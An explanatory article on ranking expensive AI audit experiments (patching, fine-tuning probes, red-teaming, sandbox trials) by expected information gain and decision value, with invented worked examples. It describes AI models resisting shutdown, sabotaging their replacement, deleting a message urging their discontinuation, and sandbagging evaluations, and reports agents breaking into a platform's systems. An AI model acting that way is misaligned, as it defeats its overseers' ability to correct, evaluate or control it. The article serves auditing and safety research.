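# Choosing which expensive interventions to run when auditing an AI model on a fixed budget

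## What is an auditor choosing between, and why not run everything?

An audit of an AI model is an investigation into whether the model has hidden or unintended dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred yet. Salt in a dry jar is soluble, and a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) may likewise have a tendency to sabotage its own replacement even if no one has tried to replace it yet. Auditors work in AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations, and they often have to reach a verdict before a company releases the model. They can choose among many experiments, but most cost too much to run thoroughly. Statisticians have worked since the 1950s on optimal experimental design, the general problem of ranking experiments in advance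 to learn as much as possible on a limited budget.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "audit", but more broadly, to mean outside verification of a company's safety and security claims. That covers governance records and staff interviews as well as the models. The narrower sense is the relevant one for choosing experiments on a model. It is close to what *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment auditing: "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors".

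### Why watching the model is not enough

One bad output does not show that a model is disposed to behave badly. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a message in which an employee recommends restricting the assistant. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists innocent explanations for such behaviour, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. An auditor can test these explanations by changing the situation. If adding a clarifying instruction stops the deletions, ambiguity probably caused them. If the deletions become more common when the assistant's goals conflict with its operators' goals, misalignment (a mismatch between what a model pursues and what people want from it) becomes a more likely explanation.

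*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the study behind that article, gives a harder case. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdown procedures far less often than other models do. Its tendency towards self-preservation may have weakened, or it may have become less inclined to meddle with any process that people have set up, while its tendency towards self-preservation stayed the same. Both hypotheses fit the shutdown results, and their predictions differ only when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown, so ten thousand more shutdown tests of the same sort would not separate them. It would help to compare situations in which interference could change the outcome with situations in which it could not, since that difference should matter mainly to a model with a tendency to preserve itself.

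Another problem with everyday use is that the interesting conditions rarely come up. Even when Järviniemi and colleagues built scenarios to give models an opportunity to misbehave, the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour.

### The four kinds of intervention

The auditor therefore runs interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model, its input or its surroundings, made to see what the changes cause. What an auditor can change depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal values, or permission to train the model further on chosen data. White-box access gives full view and control of the internals.

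Activation patching changes a model's internal values. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to later layers. The auditor saves some activations from one run, writes them over the corresponding ones in another run, and measures the effect on the output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They insert activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run one place at a time and look at how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift points to the parts of the model that process the landmark rather than those that process, say, English grammar. An auditor might use two prompts that differ only in whether the model faces replacement. The method needs white-box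 access, and its results hold only for the kinds of prompt used.

A fine-tuning probe is a short extra training run on a copy of the model, made to see what behaviour or ability it brings out. It changes the copy's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input. The auditor measures the copy before and after. This is a natural test for sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities during an evaluation. If a very small amount of training produces a very large improvement, the model probably already had the ability. Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, the auditor needs grey-box access to train on chosen data, and white-box access to change the training objective as well.

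In a red-team episode, the auditor changes only the input. Each episode is one attempt, by a person or a program, to make the model behave badly. The attempt may be a single question, a long manipulative conversation, or a trick such as writing the first few words of the model's answer for it. A person or another model then judges whether the attempt succeeded. Black-box access is enough, so more auditors can use this intervention than any other. Interpreting the results is harder. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that if researchers design a setup to bring out resistance to shutdown and then find it, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be possible to push the model into anything with a sufficiently contrived input.

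A sandbox trial changes the model's surroundings. In each trial, the model runs once as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a command line) in a simulated or isolated environment where it could misbehave. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, an assistant selects the messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The experimenters count how often that message disappears and check how the count changes when they alter a feature of the situation. Black-box access is enough here too. Sandbox trials overlap with red-teaming, since an auditor can attack an agent inside a sandbox. A workable rule is to call it red-teaming when the auditor is searching for an input that produces the bad behaviour, and a sandbox trial when the auditor is measuring how often the behaviour occurs in a chosen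 scenario.

### What an experiment costs

An auditor can't run everything, even if sandbox trials are the only intervention. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their environments, each with between two and eight settings, which gives a single environment about 7.4 million possible versions. They had 11 environments and 23 models. They collected over 600,000 samples, a very large number for the field, but that is only roughly 2,400 for each pairing of a model with an environment. They drew the settings at random so that a statistical model could estimate each feature's effect without testing every combination.

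An auditor's budget has to cover staff hours as well as computing. Staff hours often matter more, because somebody has to design the prompts, read the transcripts and work out why an experiment failed.

Time is a separate constraint from money, because a model's release date can arrive before the budget is spent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about one week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build their own testing software or rerun tests that failed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

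An auditor also has to negotiate for access, because companies worry about trade secrets and the theft of their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, with six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed in advance and no permission to query the main model involved.

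Goyal and colleagues also measured how far one resource can substitute for another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the resources each one had. In one task, the networks had to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and a view of a single layer scored 0.92. This trade-off does not carry over to other tasks. For estimating a classifier's bias between two groups of people, access hardly helped, but more queries did.

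Unlike the other things an auditor spends the budget on, set-up work can be reused in later experiments. The first patching experiment requires software that can read and overwrite activations, a set of matched prompts and a measure of the effect, but the next one may need little beyond another run of the model. Sandboxes can also be reused, though they take more work to set up. An auditor who counts all of the set-up against the first experiment will rank that experiment too low, and one who ignores set-up will start too many projects. The resources required can be large enough to change how the research is done. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run a full automated investigation for every decision about the design of their tools, so they tuned the tools on 12 models with stand-in tests that needed fewer resources.

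### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To rank experiments, an auditor needs to measure how far a result should change a belief. The prior is the probability the auditor gives a hypothesis before seeing the result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. A likelihood is the probability of the result if a given hypothesis is true. The two likelihoods that matter most in an audit are the hit rate, which is the probability of a positive result if the disposition is present, and the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of a positive result if it is absent.

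Take an invented example. The auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous disposition, and has an experiment with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Imagine 1,000 models in this position. A hundred have the disposition, and 60 of those test positive. Nine hundred do not have it, and 45 of those test positive anyway. Of the 105 positives, 60 are real:

$$P(\text{disposition}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.10\times 0.60}{0.10\times 0.60+0.90\times 0.05}=\frac{0.060}{0.105}\approx 57\%$$

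A positive result therefore raises the probability from 10% to 57%, which is a large increase but still not far from 50%. A negative result lowers it to about 4.5%.

How far a positive result moves the auditor depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 60 to 5, or 12. A second invented experiment, a very aggressive attack, gets bad behaviour out of 90% of models with the disposition and 60% of models without it. It produces bad behaviour much more often, but its ratio is only 1.5, so a positive result moves the auditor from 10% to about 14%. Kaur (2026) derives the general version of this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A red-team result's worth as evidence depends on how well the procedure tells the hypotheses apart, which a high rate of successful attacks does not guarantee.

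In a real audit, the auditor has to estimate a method's hit rate. The usual way is to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known disposition, and test whether the method detects it. An auditing game is a stricter test, in which the investigators don't know what somebody else has planted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, run under a limit on person-hours. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting quirks. In the first phase, the investigators flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. This shows that false alarms are a serious practical problem, but the whole project had only ten models, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues have 56 model organisms,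 enough for proper success rates, but all 56 have a planted behaviour, so those figures resemble hit rates and the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the confidence

An auditor can work to a fixed budget or to fixed confidence. With a fixed budget, the auditor tries to learn as much as possible within a set number of days and a set amount of computing. With fixed confidence, the auditor chooses an acceptable chance of error and gathers evidence until it meets that standard, however much time and computing that takes. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies a fixed-confidence problem outside AI safety, in which a procedure compares configurations of a service, can order costly checks, and must keep its chance of a wrong choice below a set level.

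The invented experiment above shows the difference. If an auditor has the budget for only one run and the result is positive, they have to report 57%. An auditor who has promised 95% confidence must keep going, and even a second positive result brings the figure only to 94%. That calculation assumes the two results are independent, which is optimistic for two runs of the same experiment on the same model. Audits before a release are mostly closer to the fixed-budget case, because the date is set. Regulators and the public would often prefer a promised level of confidence, but an auditor with one week may be unable to promise that honestly.

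### How far anyone has tried the method

The ranking method comes from statistics and from causal discovery, the study of learning which variables influence which others. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a paper on how AI systems that do science choose their experiments, traces the statistical side to Lindley's 1956 work and to Box and Hill's 1967 criterion for telling rival models apart. On the causal side, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites research on learning causal structure from experiments on a fixed budget and research that treats neural networks as causal systems.

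Researchers have tested parts of this on AI models, mostly one kind of experiment at a time. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) recommends starting a patching study with the measurements that need the fewest resources and adding more demanding ones only where a systematic error remains. Patching several components at once recovered the map of effects with fewer interventions than patching each one separately. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) develops adaptive tests of causal claims about a model's internals. *CART* (2026) describes a red-teaming system that tests broadly at first, then spends more of its budget on the weaknesses it has found.

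*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports a policy for testing AI agents. The policy chose which of 70 airline scenarios to run next based on earlier failures and how much harm each failure would do. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the available failures, weighted by impact, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The test replayed recorded trials, and the policy's advantage shrank as the budget grew.

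Other work has come close to this idea. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a grading prompt in which a plan for a first experiment should maximise bits of information gained divided by time to completion. An auditor would want to maximise almost exactly that quantity, but the plans are for alignment research in general. Goyal and colleagues compare resources across simulated audits but do not choose among interventions. Sheshadri and colleagues compare 13 sets of black-box and white-box tools by how often an automated investigator succeeds with them, not by information per unit of cost.

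Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no published audit that ranks patching, fine-tuning probes, red-team episodes and sandbox trials together by expected information per unit of cost. Those searches did not cover blogs or forums, and a company could have done such a ranking privately. Comparing across these four very different kinds of experiment is the untested step. It requires hit rates and false-alarm rates for each kind, all for the same disposition and good enough to put on one scale.

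## How can the worth of an experiment be calculated before it is run?

An auditor can't rank experiments by hit rate and false-alarm rate alone, because one experiment may catch more dangerous models while another raises fewer false alarms. They need a rule that combines the two rates and the prior into a single number. One rule is expected information gain, the average reduction in the auditor's uncertainty about a stated question after seeing the result. Another is decision value, the average reduction in loss from deciding after seeing the result instead of before. The two rules can rank the same experiments very differently, as a hypothetical set of experiments shows.

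| Invented experiment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching sweep | 50% | 20% | 1 | 22% | 6.5% |
| Red-team batch | 30% | 2% | 2 | 62.5% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning probe | 95% | 30% | 5 | 26% | 0.8% |
| Sandbox campaign | 60% | 5% | 10 | 57% | 4.5% |

These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of how well real methods work. The auditor's prior is 10%. Each experiment consists of many runs and ends in one verdict, positive or negative. The last two columns give the posterior after each verdict. The sandbox campaign has the same rates as the invented experiment in the previous section, which is why 57% appears again. Cost is in arbitrary units and matters only when the auditor has to divide a budget.

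### Uncertainty in bits

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty, for use in the theory of communication. It is an average of surprise. Learning that something with probability $p$ has happened carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare events carry more. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled question has an entropy of 0. At the auditor's prior of 10%, a "yes" would carry 3.32 bits and a "no" 0.152 bits, so the entropy is 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. This is the most information that the auditor could gain from any experiment, on average, about whether this model has the disposition.

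Lindley applied Shannon's idea to experiments in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. An experiment's expected information gain is the entropy before the result minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{EIG}=H(\theta)-\sum_y P(y)\,H(\theta\mid y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown (whether the model has the disposition) and $y$ is the experiment's result. The calculation for the sandbox campaign follows.

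1. A positive result has a probability of 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, and a negative result has a probability of 0.895.
2. After a positive, the probability of the disposition is 57%, which has an entropy of 0.985 bits.
3. After a negative, it is 4.5%, which has an entropy of 0.263 bits.
4. The average entropy afterwards is 0.105 × 0.985 + 0.895 × 0.263 = 0.339 bits.
5. The expected information gain is 0.469 − 0.339 = 0.130 bits.

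A positive result leaves the auditor more uncertain than before, because 57% is closer to an even bet than 10% is. A single result can raise uncertainty, but the average over all possible results never does. An equivalent version avoids negative scores for single results by scoring each one by how far it moves the auditor's probabilities, a distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (Foster, 2021) credits this version to a 1979 paper by Bernardo. A positive sandbox result then scores 0.98 bits and a negative one 0.03, and the average is again 0.130.

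### Why the least predictable result is not always the most informative

The same quantity has a second form, which starts from the result instead of the hypothesis:

$$\text{EIG}=H(y)-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H(y\mid\theta)$$

The first term is the auditor's uncertainty about how the experiment will come out. The second is noise, the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the auditor knew the truth about the model. In the sandbox campaign, a 10.5% chance of a positive has an entropy of 0.485 bits. If the model has the disposition, the chance of a positive is 60% (0.971 bits), and if it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance of a false alarm (0.286 bits). The noise is therefore 0.10 × 0.971 + 0.90 × 0.286 = 0.355 bits, and 0.485 − 0.355 again gives 0.130. The two forms always agree because the result and the hypothesis provide the same amount of information about each other.

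| Invented experiment | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching sweep | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.028 |
| Red-team batch | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.062 |
| Fine-tuning probe | 0.947 | 0.822 | 0.125 |
| Sandbox campaign | 0.485 | 0.355 | 0.130 |

An experiment can have an unpredictable result and still teach the auditor little about the model, though people often advise choosing the experiment whose result is hardest to predict. That advice would rank the patching sweep second on this menu, but the sweep has the lowest gain of the four experiments. Its result is hard to predict mainly because it gives a false alarm on one harmless model in five. A coin toss is the extreme case, since its result is as unpredictable as possible and teaches the auditor nothing about the model. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025)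 gives a less artificial example, in which a program trying to learn somebody's taste in films could ask about their favourite ice cream. The answer wouldn't help, even though the program can't predict it.

Choosing the experiment with the least predictable result is a safe shortcut only when every experiment is equally noisy. Foster adds that what counts as noise depends on the auditor's model of the experiment. For example, if the patching sweep's false alarms come mostly from long prompts, an auditor who knows this can correct for prompt length and turn part of the 0.750 bits of noise into information.

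The gain also depends on the auditor's question. If the auditor already knew the model had the disposition and wanted to know which layers were responsible, the patching sweep could well rank first and the red-team batch last. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that one can define an expected information gain for almost any quantity of interest, including a prediction about future behaviour. The auditor therefore has to write the question down before calculating the gain.

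### Information and decisions

Lindley's abstract describes the purpose of experiments as "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but an auditor usually has to help somebody reach a decision. In a 1972 review, Lindley placed information gain inside a broader theory of decisions. Under that theory, as Foster explains it, the auditor finds the best option given the posterior for each possible result, then averages the values of those options, weighted by the probability of each result. The experiment's decision value is the improvement of this average over the value of choosing without the experiment.

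In the simplest case, the auditor can only release the model or withhold it. Suppose wrongly withholding a harmless model carries a loss of 1, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one carries a loss of 3. If $p$ is the probability that the model has the dangerous disposition, releasing has an expected loss of $3p$ and withholding has an expected loss of $1-p$. These are equal when $p$ is 25%. If $p$ is 10% before the experiment, the auditor would release the model by default, so the experiment is worth something only if a positive result can raise $p$ above 25%.

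A positive result from the sandbox campaign raises the probability that the model is harmful from 10% to 57%. Withholding the model after a positive result stops 60% of harmful releases, which prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × 3 = 0.180. It also blocks 5% of harmless models, which adds an expected loss of 0.90 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. The decision value is the difference, 0.135. For the red-team batch, it is 0.090 − 0.018 = 0.072. For the fine-tuning probe, it is only 0.285 − 0.270 = 0.015, because the losses from false alarms nearly cancel the savings from hits. The patching sweep has no decision value, because a positive result raises the probability only to 22% and the auditor would release the model anyway.

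So the fine-tuning probe offers twice as much information as the red-team batch and about a fifth of the decision value.

If the loss from wrongly releasing a model rises to 30, the threshold falls to 1 in 31, about 3.2%, and an auditor who puts the probability of danger at 10% withholds by default. A positive result would only confirm that decision, so an experiment has value only if a negative result can bring the probability below 3.2%. A clean sandbox campaign leaves it at 4.5%, a clean patching sweep at 6.5% and a clean red-team batch at 7.4%, so these three experiments are worth nothing. A negative fine-tuning probe lowers it to 0.8%. Releasing after that result frees 70% of the harmless models, which avoids a loss of 0.90 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.63, but it also lets through 5% of the dangerous ones, which adds a loss of 0.10 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.15. The probe is therefore worth 0.48.

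| Invented experiment | Gain (bits) | Decision value, cost ratio 3 | Decision value, cost ratio 30 | Cost ratios at which it can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching sweep | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 to 14 |
| Red-team batch | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.6 to 13 |
| Fine-tuning probe | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 2.8 to 126 |
| Sandbox campaign | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.75 to 21 |

The decision values in the two middle columns are on different scales of loss, so they are comparable only within a column. The sandbox campaign is worth more than the fine-tuning probe at cost ratios from 0.75 to about 6.4, and the probe is worth more from there up to 126. At ratios below 0.75 or above 126, neither is worth anything.

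Whether the false-alarm rate or the hit rate matters more depends on the cost of wrongly releasing a model. When that cost is 3, cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point helps three times as much as raising the hit rate by one point, because nine models in ten are harmless. When the cost is 30, a point of hit rate is worth more than three points of false-alarm rate. An auditor who expects to approve the model should therefore look for experiments with convincing positives, which require a false-alarm rate that is very low compared with the hit rate. An auditor who expects to block the model needs a convincing negative, which requires a hit rate close to 100%. For example, a method that catches 60% of dangerous models may be excellent for raising an alarm but useless for clearing a high-stakes model.

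### When the decision is still unknown

Decision value looks like the better measure because it counts what the auditor cares about, but it requires a cost ratio, which auditors often don't have. They may be reporting to a company that has not decided how much risk it will accept, or to a regulator that will use the findings for several purposes. The options may also change, since a company could release the model with extra monitoring, release it to fewer customers, or retrain it.

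Decision value can also mislead when the auditor applies it to one experiment at a time. At a cost ratio of 3, a single patching sweep has a decision value of zero. But if two sweeps give independent results, two positives raise the auditor's probability from 10% to 41%, well above the threshold, and the pair has a decision value of 0.039. An auditor who considered only whether the next sweep could change the decision would run neither. Information gain avoids this problem because it is above zero for any experiment whose hit rate differs from its false-alarm rate. Rainforth and colleagues also note that the gains from successive experiments add up to the gain from the whole series, as long as the auditor updates after each one.

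DeGroot argued in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the line between measures of information that use a decision-maker's preferences and those that don't is less sharp than it seems. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes one connection between the two kinds. If the auditor's only decision is which probability to publish, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true, then the decision value of an experiment equals its expected information gain. Some auditors are in roughly this position, because they report how likely a disposition is and leave the release decision to others.

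In the two-option decision, an experiment's expected information gain is also its decision value added up across all cost ratios, apart from a constant that depends on the unit. This holds when the two costs are rescaled to sum to 1 and every doubling of the ratio gets equal weight, so that ratios from 1 to 2 count as much as ratios from 32 to 64. Such a weighting describes an auditor who has no idea what the cost ratio will be. For the sandbox campaign, only ratios from 0.75 to 21 contribute, and the total is 0.130 bits. Information gain is therefore a reasonable stand-in for decision value when the auditor can't say even roughly how bad each mistake would be, but a poor one when they can, because most of the ratios in that sum are then irrelevant.

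Information gain is one of several ways to measure the information in an experiment. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure, and proposed some minimum requirements. Any measure that meets them is in effect a measure of how much the likelihood ratio varies from one result to another. A positive from the fine-tuning probe is 3.2 times as likely when the disposition is present as when it is absent, and a negative is 14 times as likely when it is absent. For the patching sweep, the corresponding figures are 2.5 and 1.6. The sweep does badly on any of these measures because its results never favour either hypothesis by much.

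Some comparisons don't require the auditor to choose a measure. The sandbox campaign and the fine-tuning probe each have at least as much decision value as the patching sweep at every cost ratio. Blackwell worked on comparisons of this kind, and Lindley contrasted his own approach with Blackwell's. Such comparisons settle few questions in practice, because the red-team batch, the fine-tuning probe and the sandbox campaign each beat the other two for some combination of prior and costs, and the patching sweep still has the advantage of a low price.

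### Estimating the gain by simulation

An auditor can calculate the worth of each experiment on the invented menu with a pocket calculator, because each has two possible results and there are only two hypotheses. Real experiments have more possible results. A sandbox campaign that records how many of 100 trials went wrong in each of 12 conditions has about 10²⁴. The auditor cannot list that many, so they have to simulate results instead.

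The standard method is nested Monte Carlo, which means running one random simulation inside another. The auditor draws an imaginary truth from the prior, such as "this model sabotages its replacement in 3% of trials, but only when it sees a deadline". They then simulate the result that such a model would produce. Next they compare how probable that result was under the imaginary truth with how probable it was overall. The overall probability has no formula either, so they estimate it by averaging over many more imaginary truths. With $N$ outer draws and $M$ inner ones, the estimate is

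$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(y_n\mid\theta_n)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_n\mid\theta'_m)}$$

Nested simulation takes a lot of computing because every outer draw needs its own inner average. With 10,000 outer draws and 100 inner ones, the auditor has to calculate a million probabilities to score one version of one experiment. According to Rainforth and colleagues, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much computing, even with the best balance between the two loops, compared with 100 times in ordinary simulation. The estimate is also too high on average for any finite number of inner draws, which could affect a ranking if the bias were larger for some experiments than for others.

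There are several ways to reduce the computation. The auditor can fit a function that predicts the overall probability of any result, and then reuse it for every outer draw. The computation for fitting and for simulation then adds instead of multiplying. Other estimators are too low on average, so running one alongside the nested estimate gives a bracket around the true figure. If the brackets of two experiments don't overlap, the auditor can trust their ranking. The simplest remedy is to report results in a few categories, such as "never", "sometimes" and "often". The auditor can then sum over every category, and the error shrinks at the ordinary rate, though coarse categories lose some information.

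None of these calculations require running the model under audit, and calculating even a million probabilities may be trivial compared with a week of sandbox trials. The quality of the simulator limits the auditor more, since a gain calculated from wrong hit rates is also wrong. Rainforth and colleagues concede that rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model of the experiment.

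### Getting hypotheses and likelihoods from a language model

A simulation needs a list of hypotheses and the probability of every result under each of them. In an open-ended audit, nobody has written these down. The BED-LLM method (short for Bayesian experimental design with large language models) gets both from a language model. Choudhury and colleagues tested it mainly on 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The hidden target corresponds to the disposition, and each question to an experiment.

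On each turn, the program prompts the language model for a varied list of at least 15 candidates that fit the answers so far. It discards a candidate if, for any earlier question, the model gives the actual answer a probability below 20% for that candidate. It keeps candidates from earlier turns that still fit, and treats all the remaining candidates as equally likely. Then it has the model propose 15 questions that would split the list. For each question and candidate, it gets the model's probability that the answer would be "yes" if that candidate were the target. It uses these probabilities to calculate the second form of the gain, uncertainty about the answer minus noise, and asks the question with the highest score.

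Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with questions about an unidentified man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.17 is noise, so the gain is 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 of that is noise because the model couldn't answer even if it knew who he was, so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

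The checking step is there because language models are bad at keeping track of evidence. After being told that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also narrow to a few candidates too early. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) shows 200 guesses that a model made after being told only that a person was known for the arts and not for science. Van Gogh accounted for 93, and only six names appeared. An auditor who asked a model for its probabilities over possible dispositions could expect them to be similarly concentrated on a few options.

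Across six language models and three sets of 100 targets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over asking the model for a good question. Choudhury and colleagues also tested variants that show which parts of the design mattered. With Qwen2.5-72B and celebrities as targets, the plain model succeeded 32% of the time and BED-LLM 84%. A variant that chose the question with the least predictable answer, ignoring noise, succeeded 59% of the time. Showing the model the same questions and letting it pick the most informative one gave only 39%, so most of the gain came from explicitly calculating how informative each question was. Without the check against earlier answers, success fell to 26%, below the plain model.

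The choice between the two forms of the gain also mattered, although they are mathematically equal. A version that used the first form, which requires measuring the model's uncertainty over all possible celebrities, scored 34%. On the animal set it took 41 hours, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM. A language model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are much easier to obtain, and more trustworthy, than its probabilities over an open-ended list of names. Dispositions, like names, are free text, so the same reasoning would apply to an audit.

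BED-LLM has performed less well in later tests. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, rebuilt it for two smaller Qwen models. With the larger one, it did substantially worse than the plain model at guessing animals. It also ran 25 to 36 times slower. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tried it with a small Gemma model. It did only modestly better than the model reasoning before each question, and in some categories it did worse than the model without that reasoning. Small models may be poor sources of hypotheses and likelihoods, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because in the original tests BED-LLM raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on animals from 8% to 63%.

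Both groups responded by training a model to ask informative questions directly, without doing the calculation on every turn. Kriz and colleagues also took the likelihoods from a separate, stronger model, GPT-5. Their version beat BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game instead of about 40 minutes. Speed matters much more for a chatbot than for an auditor, who can easily wait two minutes for advice about a two-day experiment and would benefit more from better likelihoods. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports similar evidence from biology, where the task is to choose which experiment to run next. Choosing by expected information gain, with one model trained to represent beliefs and another trained to simulate results, extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that worked from a prompt alone. On one dataset,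 however, the leading methods were statistically tied.

Likelihoods would be harder for an auditor to get than for a player of 20 Questions. Any large language model can correctly answer whether a horse is a mammal, but whether a short fine-tuning run would expose a model that conceals its abilities is still a research question, and a language model's training data may contain few examples. An auditor could compare the language model's probabilities with an exact calculation on problems where the right answer is known, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does for models that choose their own experiments.

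An incomplete list of hypotheses can also make a useful experiment look worthless. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 mammals and then asked it to guess animals of every kind. With that list, the question "Is it a mammal?" yields no information, because the answer is always yes. The model did worse on other animals than it had before any training, and it did worse even on mammals than a model trained with a broader list. In an audit, if every hypothesis on the list is about self-preservation, an experiment that could only reveal loyalty to a particular company will score zero, however cheap and accurate it is.

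## How should costs and a fixed budget change the order?

The simplest way to account for cost is to divide each experiment's expected information gain by its cost. On the invented menu, the red-team batch yields 0.031 bits per unit of cost, the patching sweep 0.028, the fine-tuning probe 0.025 and the sandbox campaign 0.013. This nearly reverses the order by total gain. The sandbox campaign has the highest total gain of the four but comes last, because it costs twice as much as the fine-tuning probe and provides only slightly more information.

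An auditor should measure cost in whichever resource will run out first. If that is staff time, a probe that trains overnight may use less of it than a batch of red-team transcripts that people have to read. An auditor who knows how bad each mistake would be can divide decision value by cost instead. If one of the two mistakes is three times as bad as the other, the red-team batch still comes first, but the sandbox campaign moves up to second.

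Suppose the auditor has a budget of 10 and can run each experiment once. The table gives the main options, assuming the experiments' errors are independent.

| Invented purchase | Cost | Sum of the separate gains (bits) | Actual joint gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and patching | 3 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuning and patching | 6 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
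| Red-teaming and fine-tuning | 7 | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| Red-teaming, fine-tuning and patching | 8 | 0.216 | 0.189 |
| Sandbox campaign | 10 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

Red-teaming plus fine-tuning costs less than the sandbox campaign and yields more information. Adding the patching sweep still leaves 2 units unspent.

### Why two experiments yield less than their sum

Red-teaming and fine-tuning together yield 0.170 bits, although their separate gains add up to 0.187. If the auditor runs the red-team batch first, about 95% of the time it finds nothing, and the probability that the model has the disposition falls from 10% to 7.4%. The auditor is then less uncertain, so the fine-tuning probe's expected gain drops from 0.125 bits to 0.095. In the other 5% of cases, the probability rises to 62.5% and the probe's expected gain rises to 0.364 bits. Across both cases, the probe's expected gain averages 0.107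 bits. The separate gains add up to 0.017 bits more than the joint gain because they count twice the information that either experiment could provide.

An auditor should rank each experiment by what it would add to the experiments already chosen. In greedy selection, the auditor picks the experiment with the highest gain per unit of cost among those that fit the remaining budget, recalculates what each of the others would add, and repeats until nothing else fits.

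### When the best ratio is a bad purchase

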